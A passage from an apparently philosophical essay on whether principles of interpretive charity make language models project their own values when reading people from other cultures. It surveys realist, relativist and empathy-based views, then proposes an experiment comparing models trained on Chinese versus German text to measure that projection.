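Charity complicates the realist's position. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, considers the idea that, within certain limits, the correct account of what people believe is the one that makes most of their beliefs true. Dogramaci stresses that this is meant as a fact about what gives beliefs their content, not as advice to an interpreter. An interpreter who attributes their own moral views to others would therefore conform to the principle only where those views happen to be true.

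The idea also changes what counts as disagreement. If two communities use a moral word very differently, each may be mostly right about its own concept, so when one calls an act wrong and the other denies it, they may not be contradicting each other. Dogramaci, who defends realism, welcomes this because it answers the sceptical worry that if many communities really disagreed and none had special evidence, each would probably be wrong. But it also gives interpreters a reason to treat moral disagreements as mere differences in meaning, as critics of charity fear. Dogramaci has very distant communities in mind, such as ancient Egyptians and Aztecs, and accepts that colleagues can disagree. Chinese and German views of family duty are probably similar enough for people to disagree about the same thing.

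Extending triangulation to values is another route to realism. Myers, in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, argues that the extension works only if beliefs about what people ought to do answer to properties that are both normative and causal. On this view, the wrongness of a cruel act would help explain why people think it wrong, much as a rabbit helps explain why they say "rabbit". Ludwig doubts that Davidson held the view of desire that goes with this account. If Myers is right, a model that learned about cruelty only from text would depend on whose reactions the text records.

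Realists can also hold that the woman's career and her duty to her parents both matter. Davidson gives the example of someone who ought to stay with an ailing mother and also ought to join the resistance. He thinks both obligations can be real, even though nobody can meet both. Someone who concludes that the woman's sense of duty must be pressure because her career matters has overlooked this possibility.

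Relativists object to the lean for a different reason. As Dogramaci explains, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street hold that something is a reason for a person to act only relative to that person's own moral framework. On this view, a model that describes the woman's reasons by the standards of its training has used the wrong framework. Relativists can call this a mistake without ranking one culture's morality above another's. They can't object to the model's own answers in the same way, since those may be correct relative to some other framework.

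Defenders of the principle of humanity would say that a reader whose interpretations are skewed has ignored the person's circumstances. Zilhão similarly argues in *From Radical Translation to Radical Interpretation and Back* that empathy is a more realistic basis for interpretation than Davidson's assumption of rationality. A model's failure to adjust enough for Iraqis supports the defenders' complaint, but GPT-4o's errors about Finns suggest that adjusting only for a country's name can replace projection with stereotype.

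### The same model with different texts

Researchers could test whether an interpreter's culture causes its misreadings by training two versions of the same model, one on texts by people in China and the other on texts by people in Germany, and having both interpret the same people's values. Everything else would be the same, including the amount of text, the range of topics and the post-training. Comparing existing Chinese and American models is a much weaker test because their developers also use different methods and rules. Translating all the text into one language would help separate the effects of culture and language, though translators might change some moral words.

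Both versions would then read letters from people in China, Germany and a third country, such as Morocco. Each writer would describe a decision like the woman's and separately tell the researchers what had mattered most in making it. The researchers would also ask each version for its own view, wording the question in several ways.

If both versions give the same weight w to their own answers and are otherwise accurate, w is the difference between their readings of a person divided by the difference between their own answers. For example, if their own answers are 2.0 and 4.0, and their readings of a Moroccan woman's letter are 3.3 and 3.9, then w is 0.6 / 2.0, or 0.3.

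Different texts also teach different facts, so either version could make the same mistake as the reader of American books. To limit this, the researchers could give both versions the same extensive information about all three countries, then check that they made similar predictions about non-moral matters. As a further check, they could retrain one version to change only its own view of family duty.

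A further experiment could test charity itself by training some copies of the model to prefer readings on which people agree with it about plain facts, and others to prefer readings on which people agree with it about everything, including contested values. If only the preference for agreement about everything raised w and made the readings less accurate, charity would be safe for the background of plain facts but harmful beyond it. If the preference for agreement about plain facts had the same effects, the critics would be right that the background carries the skew. If neither preference made the readings worse, the charge that seeking agreement entrenches ethnocentrism would be much weaker.

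No result could show that people can be understood without any common ground, since Chinese and German texts both describe people who eat, raise children and grow old. The researchers would also have to train the Chinese and German versions from scratch. It would be much cheaper to train two copies of a finished model on some extra Chinese or German text, but both copies would keep the background they had learned from mostly English text. If that background is skewed, both could misread the Moroccan woman in the same way, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.
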